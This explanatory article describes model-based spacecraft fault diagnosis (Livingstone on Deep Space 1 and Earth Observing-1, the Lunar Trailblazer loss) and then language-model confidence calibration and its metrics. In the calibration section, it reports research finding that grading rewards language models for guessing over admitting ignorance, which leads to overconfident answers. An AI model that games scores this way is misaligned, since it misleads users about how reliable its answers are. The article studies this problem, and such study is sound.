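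Checking every combination would take too long for a large system, so Livingstone uses conflicts to narrow the search. On the circuit, such a search would start with the most likely candidate, that every component is healthy. This contradicts F = 10 and yields the conflict {M1, M2, A1}, so the search can skip every candidate that leaves those three components healthy, such as a fault in M3 alone. It then tries single faults in A1 and M1, which both fit, and in M2, which does not fit and yields the second conflict. These four checks find both single-fault diagnoses and rule out any other single fault.

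The saving grows with the size of the system. Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated, scaled-down version of the Cassini probe that had to enter orbit around Saturn. Its model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, giving up to about 10⁴³ combinations. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 candidates and took at most 5.5 seconds on a 1990s workstation. It kept two or three candidates in every scenario because the craft had too few sensors to distinguish between them. Livingstone also uses the model to choose the commands that use the fewest resources to restore the required function, such as opening a fuel path to the second engine.

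Later versions replaced exact probabilities with ranks. *The Livingstone Model of a Main Propulsion System* (Bajwa and Sweet, 2002) defines a fault's rank as the negative logarithm of its probability, rounded to a whole number. A fault with a probability of 1 in 100 has rank 2, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has rank 3. The ranks of independent faults add up, so two faults of rank 2 together have rank 4. Engineers can usually judge which of two faults is much more likely, even without reliable failure rates. Rounding loses detail, though, since faults with probabilities of 0.4% and 3% both get rank 2.

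Bajwa and Sweet tested their model on simulated faults in the propulsion system of the X-34 rocket plane. When a fuel-tank pressurisation valve stuck closed, the correct diagnosis came first with rank 2, well ahead of three alternatives with rank 5. When the same valve stuck open, a fault in the valve tied at rank 3 with a fault in the switch that reports its position. In another scenario, both regulators in the helium system let the pressure go too high. The leading diagnosis was a faulty pressure sensor, with rank 2, and the true explanation came second with rank 4. This order is correct given the stated priors, because one sensor fault is far more likely than two regulator faults. But an operator who read only the first diagnosis would have dismissed a real overpressure as a bad reading.

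### Why Livingstone 2 tracks several histories

The first Livingstone kept a small number of likely current states and discarded the rest. *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking* (Kurien and Nayak, 2000) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a valve driver controls two valves. The craft commands the driver to switch on, but the driver has failed, and no sensor reveals the failure. Suppose the software keeps only the most likely state, in which the driver is on. The craft then commands the valves to open, and the software records them as open. When the pump starts, the sensors show pressure at the pump but no flow beyond the valves.

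A failure of the driver would explain this, but only if it happened two steps earlier, and the software has already discarded that possibility. If the driver failed now, the open valves would stay open, so the only explanation left is that both valves closed by themselves at the same moment. With ten valves, the software would have to conclude that all ten had done so. Keeping more possibilities only delays the problem, because Kurien and Nayak can construct a similar example for any fixed fraction that the software keeps.

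Livingstone 2 keeps enough of the record of commands and readings to revise its account of what happened earlier. It ranks each possible history by adding up the ranks of the failures in it. If each failure has rank 1, a history with one failed driver has rank 1 and a history with two stuck valves has rank 2, so the failed driver comes first. The software can keep both histories and drop whichever one later readings contradict.

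A complete record would soon grow too large. For the Deep Space 1 model, each time step would add 4,041 propositions and 13,503 logical clauses. Livingstone 2 therefore adds new variables only for components that relay a command or respond to it, and it compresses the older parts of the record. The first shortcut can accept a history that earlier readings should have ruled out, but it never rules out a possible one. Compression leaves the software least able to revise its account of the distant past, which matters when a fault stays hidden for a long time.

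The history must also start from the correct configuration. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) reports that the software cannot work out a craft's initial configuration from its sensors. Operators have to start it when the craft is in the configuration the model assumes, or it raises false alarms.

### What happens when the model is wrong

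If the system description and the readings are correct, Reiter's theorem guarantees that the faulty components include every member of at least one diagnosis. In the circuit, this means that M1 is faulty, or A1 is, or M2 and at least one of M3 and A2 are. Other components may be faulty too. De Kleer and Williams point out that a program that misses some conflicts will keep too many candidates but never discard a correct one, whereas an error in the system description can lead it to discard the correct one.

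A mismatch between a model's predictions and a system's behaviour does not by itself show which of the two is wrong. De Kleer and Williams state that an engineer who is troubleshooting assumes the model is correct and attributes every mismatch to a faulty part. A scientist testing a theory instead assumes the object is as it should be, and attributes the mismatch to the model.

Suppose a splash of solder connects the wire between M1 and A1 to a neighbouring wire and pulls its value from 6 down to 4. All five components are healthy. The engineer measures X and finds 4. The method then identifies M1 as faulty with certainty, because the system description states that M1's output equals A1's input and includes no wire that could be at fault. Replacing M1 does not fix the problem. Reiter acknowledges that the theory does not cover such bridge faults, since it needs a list, fixed in advance, of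 the components that might fail.

A model can also leave out interactions between faults. Hayden and colleagues give the example of a failed regulator that sends out a pressure surge and blows a relief valve downstream. Reiter's logic can express the rule that one fault causes another, but Livingstone 2 cannot. It would treat the two faults as independent and add their ranks, so it would rank a likely chain of events as an improbable coincidence. Livingstone 2 also has trouble with a healthy relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure gets too high, because its components move between healthy modes only on command. Unless engineers work around this, the software can explain the open valve only as a fault.

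A wrong parameter can produce a diagnosis when nothing is broken. The tank in the previous section seemed to have a leak or a faulty sensor because its level rose by 30 mm instead of 40 mm. That prediction assumed a base of 1 square metre. If the base is really 1.33 square metres, 30 mm is exactly what a healthy tank would show. An engineer could test for this by draining the tank at the same net rate at which it filled. A leak would make the level fall faster than predicted, whereas a wrong area would make it fall more slowly. (A level sensor that registers only three quarters of every change would still look the same as the wrong area.)

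Wrong failure rates do less damage, because they change the order of the diagnoses without removing any. If M1's true failure rate is 10% instead of 1%, the probability that it is the faulty part in the circuit rises from 49.5% to 91.5%. Wrong rates do more damage when the software cuts the list short. In tests on digital circuits, Williams and Nayak had Livingstone stop after ten candidates, or when the next candidate was 100 times less likely than the most likely one. Under such a rule, a fault whose rate is badly underestimated may never appear on the list.

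De Kleer and Williams assume that a value stays the same after someone measures it, which excludes intermittent faults. Suppose M1 outputs 4 while the engineer reads F but recovers before the engineer measures X. The reading of 6 seems to clear M1, and A1 becomes the leading diagnosis at 94.2%, although it is healthy. Livingstone 2 has a related limitation. Hayden and colleagues report that it cannot recognise when a component recovers spontaneously, as when vibration makes a wire touch something briefly.

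A model that is too coarse hides the symptom. Livingstone works with ranges such as "above threshold" and "below threshold" instead of exact numbers. Williams and Nayak chose such qualitative models partly because small errors in the details do not cause false diagnoses. But a model of the tank that distinguished only "rising", "steady" and "falling" would miss the leak, because the level rises either way. Coarse categories can also make a diagnosis less precise after the software has detected the fault. Bajwa and Sweet simulated two pressure sensors both failing high, and then both failing low. The model gave the same four candidates each time, all combinations of "faulty" and "biased".

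Testing finds some of these errors. Bajwa and Sweet caught many unexpected interactions by running the model alone and entering commands and readings by hand. They warn that modellers tend to enter only the readings they consider relevant, so some errors appear only when the model runs with the rest of the diagnostic system.

### Diagnosing a fault that nobody listed

The 1987 method of model-based diagnosis can find faults that its engineers did not think of, because it doesn't use a list of faults. A multiplier that outputs 4 when it should output 6 is abnormal, whether the cause is a known defect or one that nobody has seen before.

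The objection is stronger when engineers also describe how components fail. They might list only one fault, in which a multiplier outputs 2 too little, and assume that adders never fail. If the adder A1 is actually faulty, the method would then name M1 as the only diagnosis that fits F = 10 and G = 12. Measuring X would show 6, which rules out M1 and leaves no diagnosis. The engineers would have no warning that their model was wrong until they took that measurement.

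Livingstone's modellers avoid this by giving components an "unknown" mode, which has a low probability and places no constraint on what the component does. If A1 had such a mode, the circuit's list would include A1 from the start, and measuring X would bring it to the top. This is a good but partial answer to the objection, because the software can locate a fault in a listed component without a description of the fault.

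Allowing for unknown faults makes diagnosis less precise, because a component in an unknown mode can output anything and is therefore hard to rule out. In the X-34 tests, "unknown fault" in the pressurisation valve remained a possible diagnosis both when the valve stuck open and when it stuck closed. Diagnosis can be more precise with a complete list of faults. De Kleer and Williams describe an earlier program, SOPHIE, that had such a list for each component. If none of a component's listed faults fitted the readings, SOPHIE could conclude that the component was healthy. Adding an unknown mode makes that conclusion invalid. Similarly, if engineers knew that components in the circuit only ever output too little, they could eliminate both pairs, since {M2, M3} requires M3 to output too much and {M2, A2} requires the same of A2. They could not eliminate either pair this way if they also allowed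 for unknown faults.

Modellers also have to assign a probability to faults that nobody has described. In the X-34 model, where a higher rank means a less likely fault, a regulator that regulates too high has rank 2 and a regulator with an unknown fault has rank 4. The model therefore treats one unknown regulator fault as exactly as likely as two rank-2 faults together. The rank of 4 cannot come from a count of past failures, so it is largely a judgement about how complete the list of known faults is. If modellers set it too high, the software will rank elaborate combinations of known faults above an unknown one. If they set it too low, the software will report "unknown" when a known fault would be a more useful answer.

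An unknown mode also gives little guidance on what to do next. Livingstone chooses recovery commands by predicting their effects, and it can't predict how a component will respond if that component might do anything. It can still look for a route that avoids the component, provided the craft has a spare. An unknown mode also has to belong to a component on the list. The solder splash belongs to none of the five, so the software would still name M1. Nor do unknown modes help with the tank with the wrong area, which has no fault to find, or with the leak that the coarse model misses, which never triggers a search.

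## What happened when spacecraft diagnosed themselves in flight

Livingstone flew as an experiment on Deep Space 1 in 1999 and, in its second version, on Earth Observing-1 from 2004. It handled almost all the faults that engineers staged. The unplanned problems arose in the software around it, which its model did not cover, and people on the ground had to work them out.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

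On Deep Space 1, Livingstone was part of the Remote Agent, an AI program that controlled much of the craft during two runs in the week of 17 May 1999. Its planner turned goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, into a timetable, and its executive turned the timetable into commands. Livingstone diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. If no repair worked, the planner made a new plan that worked around the fault.

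The team could not count on a part failing during the week of the test, so it simulated failures by sending the agent false readings. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the agent was meant to respond. In one simulation, the camera's power switch appeared to stay on after a command to turn it off. After several failed attempts, Livingstone was supposed to diagnose the switch as permanently stuck, and the planner would then produce a plan that left the camera on. In another, a device stopped communicating over the craft's data bus, and the remedy was to reset the device's connection.

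Livingstone had to diagnose less directly when a thruster valve was stuck closed, using an error in the direction the spacecraft was pointing and a model of how the thrusters turn it. It could only narrow the fault to two valves, but that was enough because the same change of control mode would compensate for either one.

Tests of this kind can miss errors in the diagnostic model. The engineers chose the readings they expected a stuck valve to produce, and Livingstone's model was based on much the same expectations, so the test would have succeeded even if those expectations had been wrong.

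Ordinary fault protection stayed on as a backup. The team set the agent to react slightly earlier. If the agent did not resolve a fault in time, fault protection would shut the agent down and handle the fault.

### A deadlock in an agent that looked healthy

The first run began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May and went smoothly through the camera fault and the start of ion engine thrusting. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that at about 7 the next morning the ground team realised the agent had not stopped the engine on time. Its plan seemed to have stalled, but telemetry indicated that the agent was otherwise healthy.

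The team sent low-level commands to the executive to gather more information, then ended the run. By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two of the executive's threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, lacked a safeguard to stop them from interfering with each other. If events happened in the wrong order, each thread would wait forever for a signal from the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

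After 3,000 independent runs on the ground without a deadlock, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the chance of a deadlock is below about 1 in 1,000 per run. That limit applies in flight only if the timing there matches the timing on the ground.

Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock. Its model listed switches, sensors, valves, thrusters, the engine and the data bus, but not the executive, so it could not assign even an unknown fault to the executive. The hardware was also behaving as the model predicted, because a healthy engine keeps thrusting until it receives a stop command. The agent's parts regularly sent "I'm still alive" messages to the ground, but these only confirm that a program is running, which may be true even if it is waiting forever.

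The ground team noticed because they knew when the command to stop thrusting was due. Bernard and colleagues describe a file of predicted events that the team had prepared so the right specialists would be on duty. Comparing events with a forecast is the same idea as comparing a measured flow with a predicted one, and it can reveal a missing command as well as a wrong reading. The ground tools could also be wrong, and one display showed the plan's progress incorrectly because its designers had not allowed for missing telemetry.

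The engineers wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run. The team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario in about ten hours, and ran it on 21 May with the bug still in place. The deadlock did not recur, but a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached the agent. The agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence and was left with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The error proved harmless. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the readings at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

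The first run met about 70% of the experiment's objectives, which were demonstrations such as detecting, isolating and recovering from a failure. The second run met the rest. Together, the runs showed that the software could do these things aboard a real spacecraft, but not how often it would succeed.

### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

Livingstone 2 had a longer trial on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000. Its model covered two imaging instruments and the recorder that stored their pictures. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, reports that the model left out the power and attitude control systems. It also left out the few components that had already failed on the satellite.

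Engineers prepared 17 scenarios, two with normal imaging and 15 with a simulated fault. In one of them, a sensor that should have registered an instrument's cover as fully open kept reporting that it was not. Livingstone 2 listed two possible explanations, that the cover had stuck partway or that the sensor had failed. When the satellite later commanded the cover to close, a second sensor reported it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so Livingstone 2 ruled out that explanation, leaving sensor failure as the diagnosis.

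In another scenario, the power to an instrument's mechanism still read "enabled" after a command to disable it. No later reading could show whether the power supply or its sensor had failed, so both explanations stayed on the list to the end. The engineers counted this as a success because the list included the true fault and the readings could not narrow it further.

Hayden and colleagues report success in 16 of the 17 scenarios. They had foreseen trouble with the other one, in which a data gate failed to open. During ground tests, the command to close the gate came before the reading that would have shown whether it had opened. The reading therefore showed a closed gate, which matched Livingstone 2's prediction, and the software missed the fault.

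Livingstone 2 monitored the satellite for at least 143 days in total. No real fault occurred in the parts it covered, so the trial could not measure how well it detects faults. It raised false alarms on two occasions. With about 15 imaging sessions a day, that is roughly one occasion per 1,000 sessions, which is a good record for software on a processor that was sometimes fully loaded.

Both false alarms resulted from missing or late information about commands. In the first, imaging overlapped with a radio downlink, and Livingstone 2 saw the effects of downlink commands that it had not received. The second came at the end of a 55-day run, when the overloaded processor delayed a message. The log shows an instrument's power turning on about 0.3 seconds before the command to turn it on. Livingstone 2 reasoned correctly from the order of events it received, but the order was wrong. (The paper's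 conclusion describes the 55-day run as free of false alarms, which contradicts its own table of results.)

Much of the integration work concerned such delays. A cover takes time to open, and the reading that confirms it takes time to arrive, so an immediate check would find a fault every time. The engineers therefore added temporary states such as "opening", in which the model accepted any reading. A timer ended each state after 8 to 40 seconds and restored the normal checks. Until then, Livingstone 2 could not diagnose that component, although it could still check others.

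The engineers also had to write extra software to supply Livingstone 2 with some of the satellite's commands. A single command could start a stored sequence, and some instruments had their own controllers, whose internal commands never appeared on the data bus. Livingstone 2 was not authorized to repair anything on this flight, and once it had reported a fault, it normally kept reporting it until someone shut the program down.

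### Why spacecraft projects did not adopt it

James Kurien, who had worked on both flights, later examined why they had led to so little further use. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010) state that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone in operations or flown it again as an experiment. They knew of no project that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis system in operations either.

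They attribute this to mistaken assumptions about how much the technology would be worth to a mission. Their method takes a mission that has already flown and estimates the most that a perfect diagnosis and recovery system could have saved it. It then identifies what must happen before a real system provides any of that value. They applied it to the Mars Exploration Rovers. *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008), an earlier paper by the same two authors, describes several "disconnects" between what the technology can do and what it does for a project's actual problems.

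An invented example shows how the value can shrink. Suppose that a rover loses 40 days to faults while it waits for people on Earth. If half of those days are due to faults in parts that the model covers, the software diagnoses 80% of them correctly, and the rover can repair half of those by itself, then the saving is

40 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 days.

Perfect diagnosis would increase the saving only from 8 days to 10, because it would not extend the model or provide more repairs. Two false alarms that each stopped the rover for three days would reduce the saving from 8 days to 2. The project would still have to pay for building and testing the model.

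Projects could also use simple rules, as Earth Observing-1 did. Most of its rules monitored a single reading. In an example from Hayden and colleagues, the satellite sends a warning if its battery charge stays below a first limit for three readings in a row. At a second limit, it turns off equipment and enters a safe state. Engineers can write and inspect such a rule quickly, and operators can turn it off if it raises false alarms. However, the rules do not recognise a faulty sensor. They also do not identify causes, so a power failure can set off many warnings at once.

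Rules can also interact in ways that are hard to follow. The satellite's power system had its own backup rule that acted if the battery voltage fell below 25.2 volts. Engineers designed it to change the recorded battery charge to 50%, a false value that would force the main rule to respond. But Hayden and colleagues warn that such hidden links between rules could have severe consequences if engineers manage them badly.

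### The case for diagnosing on board

The main argument for letting spacecraft diagnose themselves is signal delay. *Model-based Diagnosis of a Satellite Electrical Power System with RODON* (Isaksson, 2009) adds the cost of ground staff. Gaps between contacts also cause delay. Earth Observing-1 orbited close to Earth, but its contacts with the ground tended to last about 10 minutes and came about three hours apart.

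If a craft can wait safely, late diagnosis uses up mission time, and the calculation above applies. The case for on-board diagnosis is stronger when the craft has no safe state to wait in, as during a landing. Hayden and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its software mistook a brief sensor signal for touchdown and shut off the descent engine. They argue that a model covering both altitude and landing gear would have shown that the signal was inconsistent with the craft's height, and would probably have pointed to a faulty sensor.

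That may be true, but a much simpler fix would also have worked. Engineers had written a requirement to ignore the touchdown sensors until the craft was below 40 metres, but it never reached the software specification. A model-based system would have needed the same knowledge about altitude, which the same organisation could also have left out. The example supports checking sensors against each other more than any particular method of doing so.

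Research has continued since Kurien and Moreno's assessment. Djebko, Puppe and Kayal (2019), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Spacecraft*, applied the approach to SONATE, a very small satellite from the University of Würzburg. Their work does not show that operators have come to depend on such systems.

### How Lunar Trailblazer's fault protection disabled it

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA satellite meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025. Its operators lost contact the next day, and NASA ended the mission on 31 July, according to *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project. The satellite carried conventional fault protection that combined commercial software with stored command sequences.

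NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the loss to many mistaken actions by this fault protection, combined with an error in pointing the solar arrays. The table lists the main problems, and its last column separates mistakes about the satellite's condition from mistakes in the software's response.

| Problem | Cause | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Four over-voltage alarms | The alarm limit was too low, and no real over-voltage had occurred | Diagnosis (false alarm) |
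| The computer recorded a radio interface fault and rebooted | The power supply had probably reset and cut power to the radio | Diagnosis (wrong part) |
| Safe mode pointed the solar arrays away from the Sun | A fixed value in the pointing sequence had the wrong sign | Response |
| Commands to the arrays collided, and the computer rebooted again | The over-voltage response failed to stop the safe-mode sequence | Response |
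| The power system kept resetting | The response to errors on its link with the main computer caused resets | Response |
| The radio restarted in the wrong configuration | After a power reset, the software's record of the radio's state no longer matched the radio | Diagnosis (wrong state) |
| The satellite reached its limit on reboots | Fault responses had used up the reboots it allowed | Response |

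The false over-voltage alarms did so much damage because they led to resets, which undid the operators' work. Alarms that only sent a message to Earth would have wasted some of the operators' time. The team discovered that the arrays were pointing the wrong way and corrected them, but did not change the value in permanent memory. The next reset restored the wrong direction, and the battery continued to drain.

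The colliding commands came from two sets of instructions that both had authority over the satellite. The over-voltage response was supposed to stop the safe-mode sequence before giving its own commands, but its abort command was incompatible with the flight software, so the safe-mode sequence kept running. NASA's board criticised the decision to give two parts of the software this authority at the same time, and found that the engineers had not examined what would happen when several sequences ran at once.

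After losing contact, the operators could still see the satellite's bare radio signal for about four hours. They had prepared commands to turn the arrays toward the Sun and files to correct safe mode and the over-voltage limit, but the radio's configuration prevented the satellite from receiving commands or sending telemetry. The radio restarted correctly after a third reset, but the battery ran out within five minutes. The wrong record of the radio's state had prevented a rescue, unlike the wrong record of the engine's state on Deep Space 1, which proved harmless.

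People had nearly found several of these errors before launch. A power specialist had corrected the over-voltage limit in a document, but the new value never reached the software. Engineers testing how the arrays moved had also noted that the two rotated in opposite directions, but they closed the issue with a comment that the flight software allowed for this. An end-to-end test of the arrays with the final software and commands should have revealed the wrong sign, but they never ran one.

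The board also describes errors on the link to the power unit. These had appeared many times in ground tests, with a different response after each reset. The project was short of time, so the engineers left the on-board software to handle them as a fault, without knowing the cause. Fault protection can work around a problem nobody understands, but here its response caused further power resets.

On Lunar Trailblazer, Livingstone would also have needed a limit to decide whether a voltage was too high, and the same wrong limit would have caused the same false alarm. It might have done better with the arrays, because a battery that loses charge when the arrays are supposedly facing the Sun contradicts even a rough model of the power system. Noticing this did not require advanced software, however. According to the board, a power specialist who reviewed the battery's charge before the loss of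 signal would have seen a serious warning. The satellite had reported the necessary data, but its small and overworked operations team did not act on it in time.

With the original sign error in place, any command to enter safe mode, even one prompted by a correct diagnosis, would have turned the arrays away from the Sun. NASA's board concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of the problems, given enough time.

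### On-board diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Lunar Trailblazer's fault protection was unusually troubled, but its basic approach is still standard. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional systems as a combination of fixed limits, waiting times to confirm an alarm, and operator supervision. Voyager 1, whose rules date from a much earlier generation of spacecraft, still depends on the same combination.

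Spacecraft use more advanced autonomy for other purposes. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) gives examples that have flown, including Mars rovers that avoid hazards, satellites that avoid collisions and rocket boosters that land themselves. These systems mainly assess the craft's surroundings and motion, so their success does not show that a craft can determine which of its own parts has failed.

Machine learning for diagnosis is still largely at the proposal stage. Like the winner of the 2025 engine competition, Capelli and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce healthy readings, in their case from the four reaction wheels that turn a European Earth-observation satellite. After an alarm, a second step uses the network's activations to indicate the type of anomaly and the affected wheel. The researchers used real telemetry but artificial anomalies, and they did not run the system in orbit.

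The network separated normal from anomalous data almost perfectly, but each disturbance was about as strong as the normal signal. Capelli and colleagues criticise fixed limits for missing slow deterioration, yet none of their five types of anomaly was a slow drift. They set the alarm limit so that fewer than 1 in 1,000 normal samples would trigger it. A satellite that checked one sample a minute could still raise more than one false alarm a day.

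Pesola, Kolcio and colleagues propose combining learned methods with engineers' models in *A Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Framework for Automated Spacecraft Fault Detection*, in part because traditional fault management takes so much work. Such a system could use a model for the parts that engineers understand well and learned patterns for the rest, though it would also be subject to the errors of both.

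Language models have entered the field mainly as tools for people and computers on the ground. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one earlier proposal in which a model examines telemetry and documents in a simulated control room, and an operator must approve its commands. Another would put a small language model on the satellite and larger ones on the ground.

SatMend uses language models on the ground to repair satellite software during brief periods of contact. The models have to determine whether an alarm comes from faulty code, a bad setting or a different program that has stopped working. In tests with simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites, SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty programs within ten minutes, compared with 124 for the best competing method. On each simulated satellite, software separate from the programs under repair checked whether they worked again, so the result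 did not depend on the language models' own reports of success.

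## Checking a language model's confidence against its results

Livingstone's probabilities came from failure rates that engineers had written into its model, so anyone who doubted a figure could look up its origin. When a language model answers "I'm 90% sure", the figure doesn't come from a list of rates that a user could look up. The user can still check it as people check a weather forecaster, by keeping a record of results and counting how often the "90% sure" answers were right.

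Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they showed that models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were correct. They also trained models to predict, before seeing the options, whether they knew an answer. Later studies replicated these findings, but others found that models mostly overstate their confidence when asked to put it into words.

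### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

Researchers get a language model's confidence figures from token probabilities, a stated percentage, agreement among repeated samples, or a probe on the activations. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares what each approach requires.

A model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for longer answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability despite meaning the same thing. Researchers therefore often show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Most providers of commercial models do not release these probabilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran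 and Whiting (2026) also point out that a reasoning model's written reasoning largely settles the final answer before the model produces it, so the probability of the last token may reveal little about earlier uncertainty.

Asking for a percentage works with any model and takes almost no extra computing, but the percentage is text the model has learned to write. To measure agreement, a researcher asks the same question several times and counts matching answers, so eight matches out of ten give 80%. Asking ten times takes ten times the computing of asking once. A probe needs access to the model's activations and a set of past answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

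These methods can give different figures for the same answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three confidence signals from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Two of them separated right answers from wrong ones well: the percentage the model stated with its answer, and the probability it gave when asked in a second request how likely that answer was to be correct. The third, agreement with three extra samples, was clearly worse. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight matched all three extra samples, because the model repeated the same misconception each time.

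Rewording the request for a probability changed the figure by 4 to 8 points on average, although the answer stayed the same. For 4% to 9% of the answers, the change moved the figure across an 80% threshold. The study had too few wrong answers to rank the methods precisely, but it shows that a threshold tuned with one wording may not suit another.

### Scoring 100 forecasts

Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 70, and gives a probability of success for each. Calibration error compares the stated probability with the success rate. Researchers sort the tasks into groups, or bins, with similar stated probabilities, then calculate

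calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in the bin and N is the total. If the model states 90% every time, there is one bin, and the error is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points.

The Brier score measures each forecast separately:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²,

where c is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. With 90% every time, each success costs 0.1² = 0.01 and each failure costs 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

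Neither measure directly shows whether the model can distinguish its successes from its failures. Researchers call this ability discrimination and usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

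Four different sets of forecasts for the same 100 tasks give these results:

| Stated probability of success | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 tasks (54 succeed), 40% on 40 tasks (16 succeed) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60 tasks, 80% on the same 40 | 21 points | 0.22 | 0.79 |

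Stating 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which tasks to check, and adjusting the number wouldn't change that. With the forecasts of 90% and 40%, someone who checks only the 40 doubtful tasks will find 24 of the 30 failures. The forecasts of 99% and 80% are badly overconfident, but they are just as useful to someone who knows the model's past results and can therefore read 99% as 90% and 80% as 40%.

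In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97% across 554 decisions, but only 53% of the decisions were right. Rescaling the probabilities removed the average overconfidence and cut the calibration error from 44 points to 16. It didn't make the probabilities better at separating right decisions from wrong ones, as AUROC was 0.64 before the correction and 0.62 after it.

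Calibration error also depends on how researchers draw the bins. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) notes that several models often give probabilities that fall exactly on the edge of a bin, so even the rule for which bin they go in can change the result. Errors in the answer key can have a larger effect, because they make confident correct answers look overconfident. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent mistakes by hand, they found that four correct answers from DeepSeek and three from Claude had been marked wrong.

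### How training distorts confidence

Pretraining favours calibrated token probabilities, because a model's average loss is lowest when it assigns 60% to a continuation that occurs 60% of the time. Post-training often rewards correct answers instead, which favours always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the rest of the time. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of questions. A model that always gives A will be right on 60%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

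Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite GPT-4 as a model that was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. They mainly argue that grading rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Developers who select models by such scores will favour those that guess.

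Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers by an amount that depends on a stated confidence threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p). This is positive only when p exceeds 75%, so a model would have a reason to abstain below that level. The penalty alone would not make a model's stated confidence of 90% accurate, because the score depends only on the answer and not on any percentage attached to it.

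Researchers can train a model by rewarding it for stating accurate confidence, but this may only bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. When they trained one of the models with a penalty based on the Brier score, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. On a harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

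Their explanation is that this kind of training strengthens responses the model produces, so if it almost never writes "30%", it almost never receives a reward for doing so. They therefore first trained the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence, then applied the penalty. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tried.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero when they appeared as the user's to as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's.

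### What tests of recent models show

Some recent models are fairly well calibrated on particular kinds of questions. In the rheumatology tests of specialist examination questions and case descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a calibration error of 7.4 points and GPT-6 Luna had an error of 11.3. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives three sets of results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with calibration errors of 2.5 to 7.5 points and AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had errors of 7.6 to 22.2 points in the same comparisons.

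Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest Brier score in *System1-Arena* (2026), which covers 13 domains. It was also the most accurate model, at 81.1%, and higher accuracy tends to lower the Brier score even if a model's confidence never varies. By the formula above, a model that is right 81% of the time and whose confidence is always 81% scores 0.15. If both figures were 60%, it would score 0.24. In the same tests, four open models became more accurate when they could reason before answering, but not necessarily better calibrated.

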